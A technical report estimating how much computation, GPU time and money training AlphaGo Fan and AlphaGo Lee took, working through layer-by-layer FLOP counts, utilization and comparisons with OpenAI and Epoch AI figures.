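# What AlphaGo's training would have cost on hardware sold before 2015

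## AlphaGo and how computing is counted and priced

AlphaGo is a computer program that plays the board game Go, built by DeepMind, a London artificial-intelligence company owned by Google. In October 2015 it became the first program to beat a professional player on the full board without a handicap. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A position has around 250 legal moves and a game lasts around 150 moves, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess. Chess programs had reached superhuman strength by searching many moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions with a formula, but nobody had made that method work for Go.

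Two versions of the program matter for its cost. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues), a paper on a later successor, names them after their opponents. AlphaGo Fan beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games in October 2015. AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo Lee had larger networks than AlphaGo Fan and trained for longer.

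Before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, many people thought a program was at least a decade away from beating a professional Go player. It was unclear from that forecast whether hardware was the obstacle. Someone with the same design and enough money could in principle have run the same computation on processors from 2010 or 2012, either more slowly or on more of them. No published study appears to have estimated the cost, but DeepMind disclosed enough about AlphaGo's networks and training to make an estimate possible.

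### How AlphaGo works

AlphaGo has two main neural networks, and both take the board as a 19 × 19 image. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, and the value network gives a single number estimating who will win. Silver, Huang and colleagues describe the training in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. DeepMind first trained the policy network to imitate strong human players, using positions from an online Go server, until the match version picked the human's move about 55% of the time. The network then played against earlier copies of itself, and training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. DeepMind trained the value network on positions and final results from about 30 million further self-play games.

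During a game, AlphaGo uses both networks in a tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The policy network's probabilities steer the search towards likely moves. The value network scores the new position, and the program averages that score with the result of a rollout, a very fast game played to the end by a much simpler move-picker. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has explored most often.

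### FLOP, peak speed and utilization

Most of a neural network's computation consists of weighted sums, in which each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by stored weights and adds up the results. Units in the same layer do not depend on one another, so a chip with hundreds or thousands of small arithmetic units, such as a graphics processor (GPU), can compute many of them at once. In *Applications*, a chapter of their textbook *Deep Learning*, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville explain why GPUs suit this work. Video games need a card that applies the same matrix to very many points and pixels, with few "if" decisions, while moving a lot of data in and out of memory. Training a network has the same requirements. Its weights and intermediate results usually overflow the small, fast cache of an ordinary processor (CPU), and memory speed then often limits the speed of training. GPUs have much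 higher memory bandwidth than CPUs, but they have a lower clock speed and handle branching code poorly. AlphaGo's designers divided the search accordingly, running the networks on GPUs and the rollouts on CPUs.

The unit of work is the FLOP, one floating-point addition or multiplication. Networks mostly perform multiply-adds, each a multiplication followed by an addition, which count as two FLOP. This convention can cause errors, because some papers and measuring tools count a multiply-add as one. Chip makers usually count two when they state a chip's speed, so counting two for the network as well keeps the units consistent when the network's FLOP are divided by the chip's speed. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. Large training runs are easier to state in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 FLOP/s sustained for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

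A chip's peak speed is the maker's figure for the most FLOP/s it could reach in theory. The GTX 580, a gaming card from 2010, has a peak of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Datasheets list a separate peak for each number format, and the relevant one here is 32-bit, which nearly all training used before 2019. Achieved speed is the useful FLOP/s a real program gets from the chip, and utilization is achieved speed divided by peak speed. Utilization is below 100% because arithmetic units wait for data from memory or other machines, and because the sizes of a network's layers rarely fit the chip exactly. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI systems, reports utilization of 30% to 75% for networks of AlphaGo's general type on single GPUs. That range may not apply to older cards and software.

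### Two ways to estimate a training run

One method counts operations. Training shows the network an example, computes its output (the forward pass), and then works backwards through the layers to find how each weight should change (the backward pass). For every layer the backward pass needs two calculations, each about as large as the forward one, so the whole step costs about three forward passes:

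$$\text{training FLOP} = \text{FLOP per forward pass} \times 3 \times \text{number of training examples}$$

The number of examples includes repeats, so if the network goes through a data set ten times, each item counts ten times. Where a paper gives only the number of training steps, the number of examples is the steps multiplied by the size of the mini-batch, the group of examples processed together in one step.

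The forward pass comes from the network's dimensions. In a convolutional layer, the kind that makes up nearly all of AlphaGo's networks, a set of small filters slides over an image. OpenAI, in *AI and Compute*, counted the layers of DQN, an earlier DeepMind network that learned Atari games. Its first layer applies 16 filters, each 8 × 8 pixels and 3 channels deep, at 20 × 20 places:

$$20 \times 20 \times 16 \times 8 \times 8 \times 3 \approx 1.23 \text{ million multiply-adds}$$

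With the other layers, the total is about 2.55 million multiply-adds, or 5.1 million FLOP. DQN trained on 5 million mini-batches of 32 examples, or 160 million examples, so its training took about 5.1 million × 3 × 160 million = 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP.

The formula needs one change for AlphaGo. When a network is only choosing moves in a self-play game, it does a forward pass without learning, so those evaluations count once instead of three times.

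The other method starts from the machines:

$$\text{training FLOP} = \text{number of GPUs} \times \text{training time} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilization}$$

Here somebody has to supply the utilization, since few papers report it. OpenAI typically assumed 33% for GPUs and 17% for CPUs, on the strength of its own experience. It also worked out several well-known networks both ways, as a check. Multiplying out the inputs that it printed gives these totals, in petaflop/s-days:

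| Network | GPUs | Assumed utilization | By counting operations | By GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (image recognition) | 2 GTX 580 | 33% | 0.0056 | 0.0057 |
| VGG (image recognition) | 4 Titan Black | 33% | 0.099 | 0.10 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 8 K20 | 33% | 0.13 | 0.092 |
| Deep Speech 2 (speech recognition) | 16 Titan X | 50% | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Neural Architecture Search (automated network design) | 800 K40 | 33% | 22 | 31 |

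(OpenAI's own totals are mostly within a fifth of these. The exception is Seq2Seq, for which it printed 0.085 by counting, where its inputs multiply to 0.13.)

The two methods never differ by more than a factor of about 1.4, which is closer than one might expect when the utilization figure is basically a rule of thumb. The agreement depends partly on judgement, though. OpenAI used 50% for Deep Speech 2; at its usual 33%, the GPU-time estimate would have been 0.16, little more than half the count-based estimate. OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of 2 to 3, which is a sensible margin for AlphaGo too.

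Counting is the better method where the details exist, because it requires no guess about utilization. Epoch AI prefers it for the same reason in *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models. Both methods are possible for AlphaGo Fan. The published account gives the networks layer by layer, the number of training steps, and the number of GPUs and the time for each main training stage, but does not identify the GPU model.

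The second formula can be reversed to find how many GPU-days the work would take on an older card, by dividing the total FLOP by the FLOP that card achieves in a day. One petaflop/s-day, for example, is about 1,900 days of work for a single GTX 580 at 33% utilization. If the FLOP total came from GPU time, and the old card reaches the same fraction of its peak as the original did, utilization cancels out and only the ratio of peak speeds matters. If the total came from counting operations, an error in the old card's utilization carries over to the estimate, so assuming half the true utilization doubles the GPU-days.

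### Purchase, amortized and rental cost

There are three common ways to convert GPU-days into dollars, and *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for each.

Purchase cost is the price of buying all the machines, including the GPUs, the servers that hold them and the network between the servers. Cottier and colleagues multiply the price of a bare GPU by about 1.64 for the server and then by 1.23 for the network, which roughly doubles it. Both factors come from Nvidia systems sold from 2016 onwards, so applying them to machines from 2008 to 2014 assumes that servers and networks added a similar proportion to the price then.

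Amortized cost is the share of the purchase price that the run uses up. Hardware loses value as better chips appear, and Cottier and colleagues put the loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 28%. For runs much shorter than a year they simplify this to

$$\text{amortized cost} = \text{value per chip at the start} \times \frac{\text{chip-hours}}{8{,}760} \times 0.32$$

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. They then add electricity, on average 9% of the combined total.

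Rental cost is the price per chip-hour from a cloud provider, multiplied by the chip-hours.

If a team buys 100 new GPUs at $1,000 each and trains for 30 days, the purchase costs about $200,000 with servers and network, while the amortized cost of that month is about $5,300 before electricity. In real cases, Cottier and colleagues found that buying the hardware cost one to two orders of magnitude more than the amortized cost. For GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, the hardware cost $800 million to buy and $40 million amortized. The researchers' rental estimates were about twice their amortized ones on average.

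The right figure depends on who is paying. Amortized cost suits a company like Google, which has other work for the machines as soon as the run ends. A university group that buys a cluster for one project, with no other use for it, pays something much closer to the full purchase price, minus the resale value of the cards. Rental cost suits a team that needs the machines for only a month, provided that somebody is renting them out. The price data of Cottier and colleagues begin in 2015, so rental prices for earlier years have to come from elsewhere.

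Prices in the text are in dollars of the year given, so "$500 in 2010" is not adjusted for inflation. Cost tables use 2024 dollars.

### Three separate bills

The cost of AlphaGo can mean three different things, and one may have been affordable in a year when the others were not.

In its narrowest sense, the training cost covers only the final run, which produced the networks used in the match, and not earlier experiments. Operation counts are a good measure of this cost. A team with slower cards can also compensate, up to a point, by letting the run take longer.

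Match hardware is a different sort of expense because matches are timed. Fan Hui and AlphaGo each had one hour per formal game plus three 30-second overtime periods, so a slow processor could not make up for its slowness by running longer. AlphaGo Fan spread its search over 176 GPUs, and AlphaGo Lee used 48 TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks. The expense depends on how many machines must run at the same time, even if they run for only a few days.

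The cost of the whole project also includes failed runs, smaller test networks, evaluation games and salaries. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a large language model takes 1.2 to 4 times the computing of its final run, and that research staff account for 29% to 49% of the total cost when equity is counted as pay. Those ratios come from language models of 2020 to 2023, built by teams that had to find out what worked, and may fit a Go program of 2015 only loosely. A team in 2012 that already had AlphaGo's finished design would have needed far fewer experiments than DeepMind did, while a team without it might have needed more.

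## The operations in AlphaGo Fan's training

Training AlphaGo Fan took about 8.4 × 10^19 FLOP, just under one petaflop/s-day, if DeepMind ran each training stage once. This figure comes from counting operations, using the size of every layer and the number of positions in the supervised and value-network stages, which Silver and colleagues report. They also report the number of self-play games but not their length, so the main guess in the count is the number of moves per game.

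### One position through the networks

The policy network receives the board as a stack of 48 planes, each a 19 × 19 grid of numbers. Some planes mark where the stones are, and others mark how long ago a move was played or how many liberties (adjacent empty points) a chain of stones has. The first layer slides 192 filters over this stack, and each of the next eleven layers slides 192 filters over the previous layer's output. Every layer pads the edge of its input with zeros to keep its output 19 × 19, so every filter is applied at 361 places.

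The multiply-adds for one position are then:

| Layer | Filters | Calculation | Multiply-adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192, each 5 × 5 and 48 deep | 361 × 192 × 25 × 48 | 83.2 million |
| 2 to 12 | 192 per layer, each 3 × 3 and 192 deep | 11 × (361 × 192 × 9 × 192) | 1,317.5 million |
| 13 | 1, 1 × 1 and 192 deep | 361 × 192 | 0.07 million |
| Total | | | 1,400.7 million |

At two FLOP per multiply-add, one forward pass takes 2.80 billion FLOP (GFLOP). A training pass takes three times as much, 8.40 GFLOP.

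The factor of three is very slightly too high here. Epoch AI points out that a network's first layer needs only one of the two backward calculations, because there is no earlier layer to pass the error back to. That would take 2% off AlphaGo's training pass. The count also leaves out the bias terms and the rectifiers (the step that sets negative outputs to zero), which add less than 0.1%, and the work of updating the weights. The update can add a lot of work when mini-batches are small, but AlphaGo's policy network has only about 3.9 million weights and uses nearly all of them at 361 places. A mini-batch of 16 positions takes 67 billion multiply-adds, so updating the weights once at the end adds very little.

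The value network has almost the same architecture as the policy network, but it has one extra input plane, for the colour to play, and ends in two small fully connected layers that reduce the board to a single number. Its forward pass takes 1,402.6 million multiply-adds and its training pass takes 8.42 GFLOP.

The eleven middle layers account for about 94% of the operations. Their operation count grows with the square of the number of filters, because adding filters to one layer also makes the next layer's filters deeper. DeepMind also trained policy networks with 128, 256 and 384 filters. The 256-filter version needs 1.75 times the operations of the 192-filter version used in the match. It predicted human moves slightly better but was slower to evaluate during the search.

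### Learning from human games

For the first stage, DeepMind took 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong amateurs on the KGS server. It set one million positions aside for testing, and used all eight rotations and reflections of the rest, which makes about 227 million distinct inputs. Training ran for 340 million steps with a mini-batch of 16:

$$340 \text{ million} \times 16 \times 8.40 \text{ GFLOP} \approx 4.6 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOP}$$

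That is 5.44 billion positions, or about 24 passes through the enlarged data set, and processing them takes more than half of the operations in training.

The 340 million steps must be the total across all 50 GPUs, not the number each GPU ran. The count is ambiguous because the GPUs worked asynchronously. Each took its own mini-batch, computed a correction to the weights and sent it in without waiting for the others. If each GPU had run 340 million steps, the total work would have been 50 times larger, and finishing it in the roughly three weeks the stage took would have needed about 25 × 10^12 FLOP/s (25 TFLOP/s) of useful speed from each GPU. That is several times the peak of any card then on sale.

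DeepMind discarded any update that was more than 100 steps out of date when it arrived, and the paper does not say whether the 340 million steps include those. There were probably few. With 50 GPUs of similar speed, around 49 other updates arrive while one GPU computes its own, so only a GPU running at less than half the speed of the rest would have had updates discarded.

### Learning from games against earlier versions

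The second stage took relatively few operations. The policy network played 1.28 million games, in 10,000 mini-batches of 128, against opponents drawn at random from a pool of its earlier versions. DeepMind added the current network to the pool every 500 mini-batches so that it would not learn to beat only its latest version. After each mini-batch, the program replayed the games to adjust the network's weights.

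Every move needs one forward pass to choose it and one training pass to learn from it. The paper gives no average game length. The conventional figure for Go is around 150 moves, and the KGS data work out at 184 moves a game, with passes left out. But people resign when they are losing, while these games ran until they ended under the rules, so they were probably longer. Taking 250 moves:

$$1.28 \text{ million} \times 250 \times (2.80 + 8.40) \text{ GFLOP} \approx 3.6 \times 10^{18} \text{ FLOP}$$

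If the network learned only from its own moves, the figure falls to 2.2 × 10^18. Either way, the stage is less than 5% of the total, and 50 GPUs finished it in a day.

### Thirty million games for the value network

The value network trains on positions labelled with the results of their games. DeepMind first trained it on the KGS games. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised the games instead of learning to judge positions. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on its training positions and 0.37 on new ones.

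DeepMind fixed this by taking only one position from each game, which meant playing over 30 million games. For each game, the program drew a random number *U* between 1 and 450. The network trained on human games played the first *U* − 1 moves, the program then made one completely random legal move, and the stronger network from the second stage played the rest. The position right after the random move went into the data set, labelled with the game's final result. With this data set, the error on new positions fell to 0.234, close to the 0.226 on the positions used in training.

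None of this play involves learning, so each move costs one forward pass:

$$30 \text{ million} \times 250 \times 2.80 \text{ GFLOP} \approx 2.1 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOP}$$

At 200 moves a game it would be 1.7 × 10^19.

The random draw of *U* may have required extra computation. If a game ended after 250 moves and *U* was 300, there was no position to save. The paper does not say what happened to such games. If DeepMind discarded them, a 250-move game would have produced a position only 250 times in 450, and each saved position would have taken an average of 250 ÷ (250/450) = 450 moves. (The game length cancels out, so this holds for shorter games too.) Self-play would then have taken 13.5 billion moves and 3.8 × 10^19 FLOP.

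### The estimate of 600 billion moves

A magazine article of August 2016 gave a far larger figure for self-play, 600 billion moves, by assuming 100 playouts of 200 moves for each of the 30 million positions. It therefore estimated that a team with four GPUs would need 2,411 days for self-play, the most time-consuming part of AlphaGo to reproduce, and about 360 days to train the networks. That many moves would take 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP, twenty times this report's total for everything, including self-play.

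The factor of 100 is a mistake. Silver and colleagues state that each game supplied only one training example, labelled with the result of that game. The label is noisy, since a winning position is sometimes lost, but training on squared error pushes the network towards the average result over many similar positions, so it does not need a hundred playouts of each one.

The figure of 100 playouts probably comes from a test of the finished value network elsewhere in the paper, not from the way its training data was made. One graph compares the network's accuracy with that of rollouts on positions from human expert games. For the rollouts, DeepMind played out each position 100 times and averaged the results. DeepMind reported that the value network was nearly as accurate as rollouts with the strong policy network while using 15,000 times less computation, which is what 100 playouts of about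 150 moves would give.

With the error corrected, the article's assumptions give 6 billion moves and 24 days on four GPUs. That is still too optimistic, because the article assumed 720 moves a second per GPU. DeepMind reports 4.8 milliseconds per evaluation for its policy network, and at that speed four GPUs would need 83 days. This is much less than the year of training, so the order of difficulty is the reverse of the article's.

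### The value network and the total

Training the value network took 50 million mini-batches of 32 positions, or 1.6 billion positions at 8.42 GFLOP each, for a total of 1.35 × 10^19 FLOP. Training used each of the 30 million distinct positions about 53 times. This took the equivalent of 160 forward passes per position, fewer than the 250 needed to generate each one.

| Stage | Positions or moves | Total FLOP | GPU-days |
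|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | 5.44 billion | 4.6 × 10^19 | 1,050 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.32 billion | 0.36 × 10^19 | 50 |
| Self-play games | 7.5 billion | 2.1 × 10^19 | not published |
| Value network | 1.6 billion | 1.35 × 10^19 | 350 |
| Total | | 8.4 × 10^19 | 1,450 plus self-play |

The total is 0.97 petaflop/s-days. That is about ten times the computation used to train VGG, three times that for Deep Speech 2, and 170 times that for AlexNet, all estimated by the same method.

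A fifth component, the fast move-picker that AlphaGo uses for rollouts, adds almost nothing to the count. It is a linear formula over small stone patterns, trained on 8 million positions, and needs perhaps a few thousand additions per position, compared with billions for the policy network. The count also excludes the work of applying the rules of Go and preparing the input planes, because it is not floating-point work and DeepMind did it in advance for the human games.

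The more serious omission is that DeepMind went through the training pipeline twice. On the second pass, it used the value network from the first to reduce the noise in the reinforcement-learning stage, which the paper says gave "a small performance boost". If the match networks came from the second pass, the first pass counts toward their training. DeepMind had no reason to repeat the supervised stage, which does not depend on the value network, but repeating the other three adds 3.8 × 10^19 FLOP and brings the total to 1.2 × 10^20. If DeepMind also discarded the games that ended too early, in both passes, the total rises to 1.6 × 10^20, or 1.8 petaflop/s-days.

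So AlphaGo Fan's final run took between one and two petaflop/s-days. The lower end is the relevant figure for rebuilding it on older machines, because the second pass gave only a small improvement and a team short of computing power would skip it.

### How fast the GPUs ran

The other method, multiplying GPU time by speed, gives a much higher answer. The three stages with published times used 50 GPUs for about three weeks, a day and a week, or 1,450 GPU-days. Where a paper does not name its GPU, as here, Epoch AI recommends the average peak speed of the GPUs in that year's papers, which for 2015 is 4.96 TFLOP/s. At OpenAI's usual 33% utilization:

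$$1{,}450 \times 86{,}400 \text{ s} \times 4.96 \times 10^{12} \times 0.33 \approx 2.1 \times 10^{20} \text{ FLOP}$$

With the 40% utilization rate that Epoch AI suggests for networks other than language models, the estimate would be 2.5 × 10^20 operations. Counting operations gives 6.3 × 10^19 for the same three stages, three to four times less. In OpenAI's worked examples the two methods never differed by more than a factor of 1.4, so AlphaGo is unusual in some way.

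Dividing the counted operations by the GPU time gives the speed that each GPU actually achieved. In the supervised stage:

$$\frac{4.57 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOP}}{1{,}050 \times 86{,}400 \text{ s}} \approx 5.0 \times 10^{11} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

That is about 500 GFLOP/s, or 60 training positions a second. The value network's week of training works out to 445 GFLOP/s. The day of reinforcement learning works out to between 520 and 830 GFLOP/s, depending on whose moves the network learned from. This range assumes 250 moves a game, which is a guess.

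How poor this is depends on the card. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the same analysis as *AI and Compute* under another title, lists the peak speeds of several cards of the period, and 500 GFLOP/s is a small share of all of them:

| Card | Peak speed (TFLOP/s) | Utilization at 500 GFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| K20 | 3.5 | 14% |
| K40 | 4.2 | 12% |
| Titan Black | 5.1 | 10% |
| Titan X | 6 | 8% |
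| K80 | 8.5 | 6% |

(The K80 is two processors on one card. If DeepMind counted each processor as a GPU, its row should read 12%.)

The obvious suspect is the network between the machines. Fifty GPUs were updating one set of weights, and each had only 16 positions to work on before it had to exchange data with the rest. That may well have cost something, but the paper's timings suggest that it was not the main cause. DeepMind measured how long a single evaluation of the policy network takes, with nothing to exchange between GPUs and no learning:

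| Filters per layer | GFLOP per evaluation | Time (ms) | Implied speed (GFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.28 | 2.8 | 460 |
| 192 | 2.80 | 4.8 | 580 |
| 256 | 4.91 | 7.1 | 690 |

So a GPU evaluating the match network on its own ran at 580 GFLOP/s, not much faster than one taking part in the 50-GPU training run. Nor was the trouble that the GPU handled only one position at a time. Evaluating all eight rotations and reflections together took 36.8 milliseconds, or 4.6 each, which is hardly an improvement on 4.8. (Elsewhere the paper gives 3 milliseconds per move for the policy network, which would imply 930 GFLOP/s. It does not explain the difference.)

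Most likely, the software of 2015 ran these layers, which apply small filters to a small board, at a fraction of the chip's peak speed. This is an inference, because the paper does not state whether the timings and the training used the same type of GPU, but the numbers are consistent with each other. Epoch AI quotes a subjective estimate of 10% utilization for projects that do not put much effort into optimization, and the inferred utilization for AlphaGo is about the same.

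AlexNet trained for five to six days on two GTX 580s, cards from 2010. OpenAI's operation count for that training is 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP, so each card achieved about 510 GFLOP/s. One of DeepMind's GPUs achieved the same speed five years later, although the GTX 580 had only a third of the peak speed of the average 2015 GPU. AlexNet has larger images and differently shaped layers, so a GTX 580 would not necessarily have trained AlphaGo's networks as fast as DeepMind's GPUs did. Still, scaling AlphaGo's 1,450 GPU-days by the ratio of peak speeds would probably overstate how long the same work takes on an old card.

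The achieved speed also gives a rough estimate of the missing GPU time for the self-play games. At 4.8 milliseconds a move, 7.5 billion moves take about 420 GPU-days; at 3 milliseconds, they take 260. The reinforcement-learning stage provides a separate check because its games came from the same kind of network. Scaling its 50 GPU-days up to 30 million games and subtracting the time spent on learning gives 290 to 470 GPU-days, regardless of average game length. DeepMind's 50 GPUs would have needed between five and ten days to play the games. Including them brings the whole pipeline to roughly 1,700 to 1,900 GPU-days for one pass.

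### Epoch AI's higher figure

Epoch AI's table of training computation lists AlphaGo Fan at 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP, 4.5 times the count above. The table does not show how that figure was calculated, so any explanation of the gap must be partly inferred.

A difference in counting conventions can be ruled out. Epoch AI counts a multiply-add as two FLOP and a training pass as three forward passes, exactly as here. Its entries for simpler networks also agree with OpenAI's counts: 4.7 × 10^17 for AlexNet, the same as OpenAI's rounded figure, and 2.8 × 10^15 for DQN against 2.4 × 10^15. (Seq2Seq is an exception. Epoch AI has 5.6 × 10^19, about five times what OpenAI's inputs give.)

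Epoch AI's figure of 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP appears to have been calculated from GPU time. Spread over the 1,450 published GPU-days, it requires 3.0 TFLOP/s from each GPU. A K80 would reach that at 36% utilization, which is an ordinary assumption. The average 2015 card would need 61%, which would be unusually high unless Epoch AI also added GPU time for the self-play games, lowering the utilization required. At 40% utilization, the average card would take about 2,200 GPU-days to perform that many operations, some 770 more than DeepMind published.

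Both routes assume a higher utilization than AlphaGo seems to have reached. For 3.8 × 10^20 to be right, DeepMind's GPUs would have had to perform six times as many useful operations in training as the published step counts allow, at several times the speed the paper reports for a single GPU evaluating the same network. Including the second pass and the discarded games raises the count only to 1.6 × 10^20. Epoch AI prefers to count operations, which favours the lower figure.

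Both numbers could still be called correct by the database's own standards. Epoch AI labels an entry "Confident" if it may be off by up to a factor of 3, "Likely" for a factor of 10 and "Speculative" for a factor of about 30. The two numbers differ by a factor of 4.5, which is within the range for "Likely" but not for "Confident". That gap is tolerable on a chart covering seventy years of machine learning, but it is large for a price, where it could turn a $100,000 run into one of $450,000.

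Even at the lower figure, AlphaGo Fan's training used much more computation than was usual for its time. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) describes a new class of very large training runs that began with AlphaGo in late 2015 and used 10 to 100 times the computation of other systems. The paper's fitted trend for the years up to 2016 ends at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP. The counted total for AlphaGo Fan is 28 times that, but far below the 4 × 10^21 FLOP at which the paper's separate trend for large runs begins.

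## AlphaGo Lee's training and its unpublished parts

AlphaGo Lee's training probably took roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP, about 24 times as much as AlphaGo Fan's, but that estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten. DeepMind never published a full description of this version, only a short passage in the methods section of the 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, the successor that learned without human games.

In that passage, Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Lee as similar to AlphaGo Fan in most regards. Its policy and value networks were larger, with 12 convolutional layers of 256 filters, and were trained for more steps. Its value network was trained on fast games that the full AlphaGo program, including search, played against itself, whereas AlphaGo Fan's was trained on games played by the policy network alone. DeepMind repeated this procedure "several times". They don't give the number of games,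 the length of each search, the number of rounds or the number of training steps.

The only published training time is "several months". That is calendar time, so it can't be used to work out how many machines were running or whether they were idle between rounds. If the work began after the Fan Hui match, it lasted at most five months.

Okun, reporting on a May 2017 talk in China by AlphaGo's lead researcher, David Silver, wrote that AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee both trained on hundreds of thousands of skilled human games. AlphaGo Lee's policy network therefore needed a supervised stage like AlphaGo Fan's, but the network was bigger.

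### The wider networks

Going from 192 to 256 filters multiplies the computation per position by 1.75, as it did for the 256-filter policy network that DeepMind tested for AlphaGo Fan. One forward pass takes 4.9 GFLOP instead of 2.8, and one training pass takes 14.7. This assumes that DeepMind kept the first layer's 5 × 5 filters and the 48 input planes.

That change alone would be easy to price. It would raise the supervised stage from 4.6 × 10^19 to 8.0 × 10^19 FLOP at the same number of steps, and the other stages in proportion. The new way of making self-play games has a much larger effect.

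### Self-play with search

A value network learns to predict who wins when particular players finish the game from a given position. If those players are weak, it learns who wins after weak play. AlphaGo with its search is far stronger than its policy network alone, so the results of its games are better labels. A better value network makes the search stronger, and DeepMind can train the next value network on new games played by the stronger program.

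The policy network alone needs one forward pass to choose a move. A search needs hundreds. As Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Fan's search in the 2016 paper, the value network evaluates each new position that a simulation reaches, and the policy network evaluates only positions that the search has visited often enough. The program adjusts that threshold so that the policy network's queue grows no faster than the GPUs can clear it. A position can therefore cost one network evaluation or two. The self-play total is:

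$$\text{self-play FLOP} = \text{games} \times \text{moves per game} \times \text{evaluations per move} \times \text{FLOP per evaluation}$$

For a million games of 200 moves, with 400 evaluations a move:

$$10^6 \times 200 \times 400 \times 4.9 \times 10^9 \approx 3.9 \times 10^{20} \text{ FLOP}$$

That is more than four times as much as all of AlphaGo Fan's training, for a thirtieth as many games as its value network used. Each game costs about 560 times as much as one of AlphaGo Fan's.

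(The 200 moves are a guess, lower than the 250 assumed for AlphaGo Fan's self-play because a program that searches can recognise a lost game and resign. AlphaGo Fan resigned its matches when it put its chance of winning below 10%.)

### How much searching fits into a fast move

*Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (2018), a DeepMind paper on tuning the program's settings automatically, gives the best clue to the number of evaluations. It reports that DeepMind generated its training games with a very short search time, for example 0.25 seconds a move, but does not tie that figure to AlphaGo Lee or any other version.

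DeepMind reported that a 256-filter policy network takes 7.1 milliseconds per evaluation, so one GPU can run about 35 evaluations in a quarter of a second. The single-machine version of AlphaGo, with eight GPUs, would run about 280.

TPUs are much faster. Okun gives AlphaGo Lee's speed in play as 100,000 positions a second, or about 2,100 for each of its 48 TPUs. At that rate, one TPU would process 520 positions in a quarter of a second, and a machine with four TPUs would process 2,100. AlphaGo Zero's figures support this. It made 1,600 evaluations in about 0.4 seconds on four TPUs, with a network that takes 16.2 GFLOP per position, so each TPU performed about 16 × 10^12 operations a second. AlphaGo Lee's speed works out to between 10 × 10^12 and 20 × 10^12 operations a second per TPU, depending on whether each position went through one network or both.

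A reasonable middle value is 400 evaluations a move, between the figures for an eight-GPU machine and a single TPU. But the plausible range runs from below 100 to above 2,000, and nothing published narrows it.

DeepMind also had to tune these fast players separately, because the best settings for a very short search differ from those for a match. Tuning four versions of them gained between 129 and 300 Elo points. A 300-point gain means beating the untuned player about 85% of the time. The estimates below don't include the computation used for the tuning games.

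### Low, middle and high totals

The number of games is just as uncertain. AlphaGo Fan's value network needed 30 million separate games to avoid memorising results. AlphaGo Zero used only 4.9 million games in its three-day run, with positions taken from throughout each game, but its single network learned moves and results together, which helps to prevent memorising. AlphaGo Lee still had a separate value network, which suggests that it needed a large number of games, but the cost of generating each game suggests a smaller number.

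All three cases in the table assume that AlphaGo Fan played the first round of games, so the total includes the cost of training AlphaGo Fan.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play games, all rounds together | 1 million | 5 million | 30 million |
| Moves per game | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Evaluations per move | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Rounds of value-network training | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Steps per training run, compared with AlphaGo Fan | same | 2 times | 4 times |
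| **FLOP, in units of 10^20** | | | |
| Self-play | 1.0 | 20 | 118 |
| Training the policy network | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Training the value networks | 0.7 | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| AlphaGo Fan's training | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Total** | **3.3** | **23** | **127** |

The low case is close to the minimum, since DeepMind trained for more steps than before. Self-play makes up less than a third of the total in the low case, 84% in the middle case and 93% in the high case. The high case could equally represent 5 million games with 2,400 evaluations a move.

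All three cases are compatible with "several months". The low case's games would take the 50 GPUs that trained AlphaGo Fan about 33 days. The middle case's games would take the 48 match TPUs 29 days. The high case's would take the same TPUs 175 days, slightly more than the time between the two matches, so DeepMind would have needed a few more of them. Thirty million games at 2,100 evaluations a move would come to 6 × 10^22 FLOP and need nearly 300 TPUs for five months. Google could have supplied that many, so this cannot be ruled out, but AlphaGo Lee's training would then have used more than twice as much computation as the three-day training run of the AlphaGo Zero version that beat it.

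The factor of ten comes from multiplying two poorly known numbers, the number of games and the evaluations per move. If each is known to within a factor of 5 and their errors are independent, their product is known to within a factor of 5^√2, or 9.7. The network size is published, and the length of a game is unlikely to be off by more than a third.

### Epoch AI's figure for AlphaGo Lee

Epoch AI's table of training computation lists 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP for AlphaGo Fan and 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP for AlphaGo Lee. The AlphaGo Lee figure is within 20% of the middle case above, but the agreement is weak evidence, because doubling the assumed number of games would be easy to defend and would nearly double the middle total.

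The table does not show how the figure was calculated. The AlphaGo Lee entry cites the 2016 paper, which describes AlphaGo Fan, and its value is exactly five times AlphaGo Fan's. Someone may have scaled up the earlier estimate for the bigger networks and longer training, but this is a guess, and the ratio could be a coincidence. Both of Epoch AI's standard methods require assumptions here, because counting operations needs the number of games and the hardware method needs the number of machines.

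The table gives no margin of error for the entry either. In its current database, Epoch AI uses its loosest label, "Speculative" (a factor of about 30), for some models whose developers give only vague information, such as "months" of training time. DeepMind gave the same information for AlphaGo Lee. A factor of ten, which Epoch AI labels "Likely", is a little more optimistic but defensible, because the size of the networks is known and the search time is partly known.

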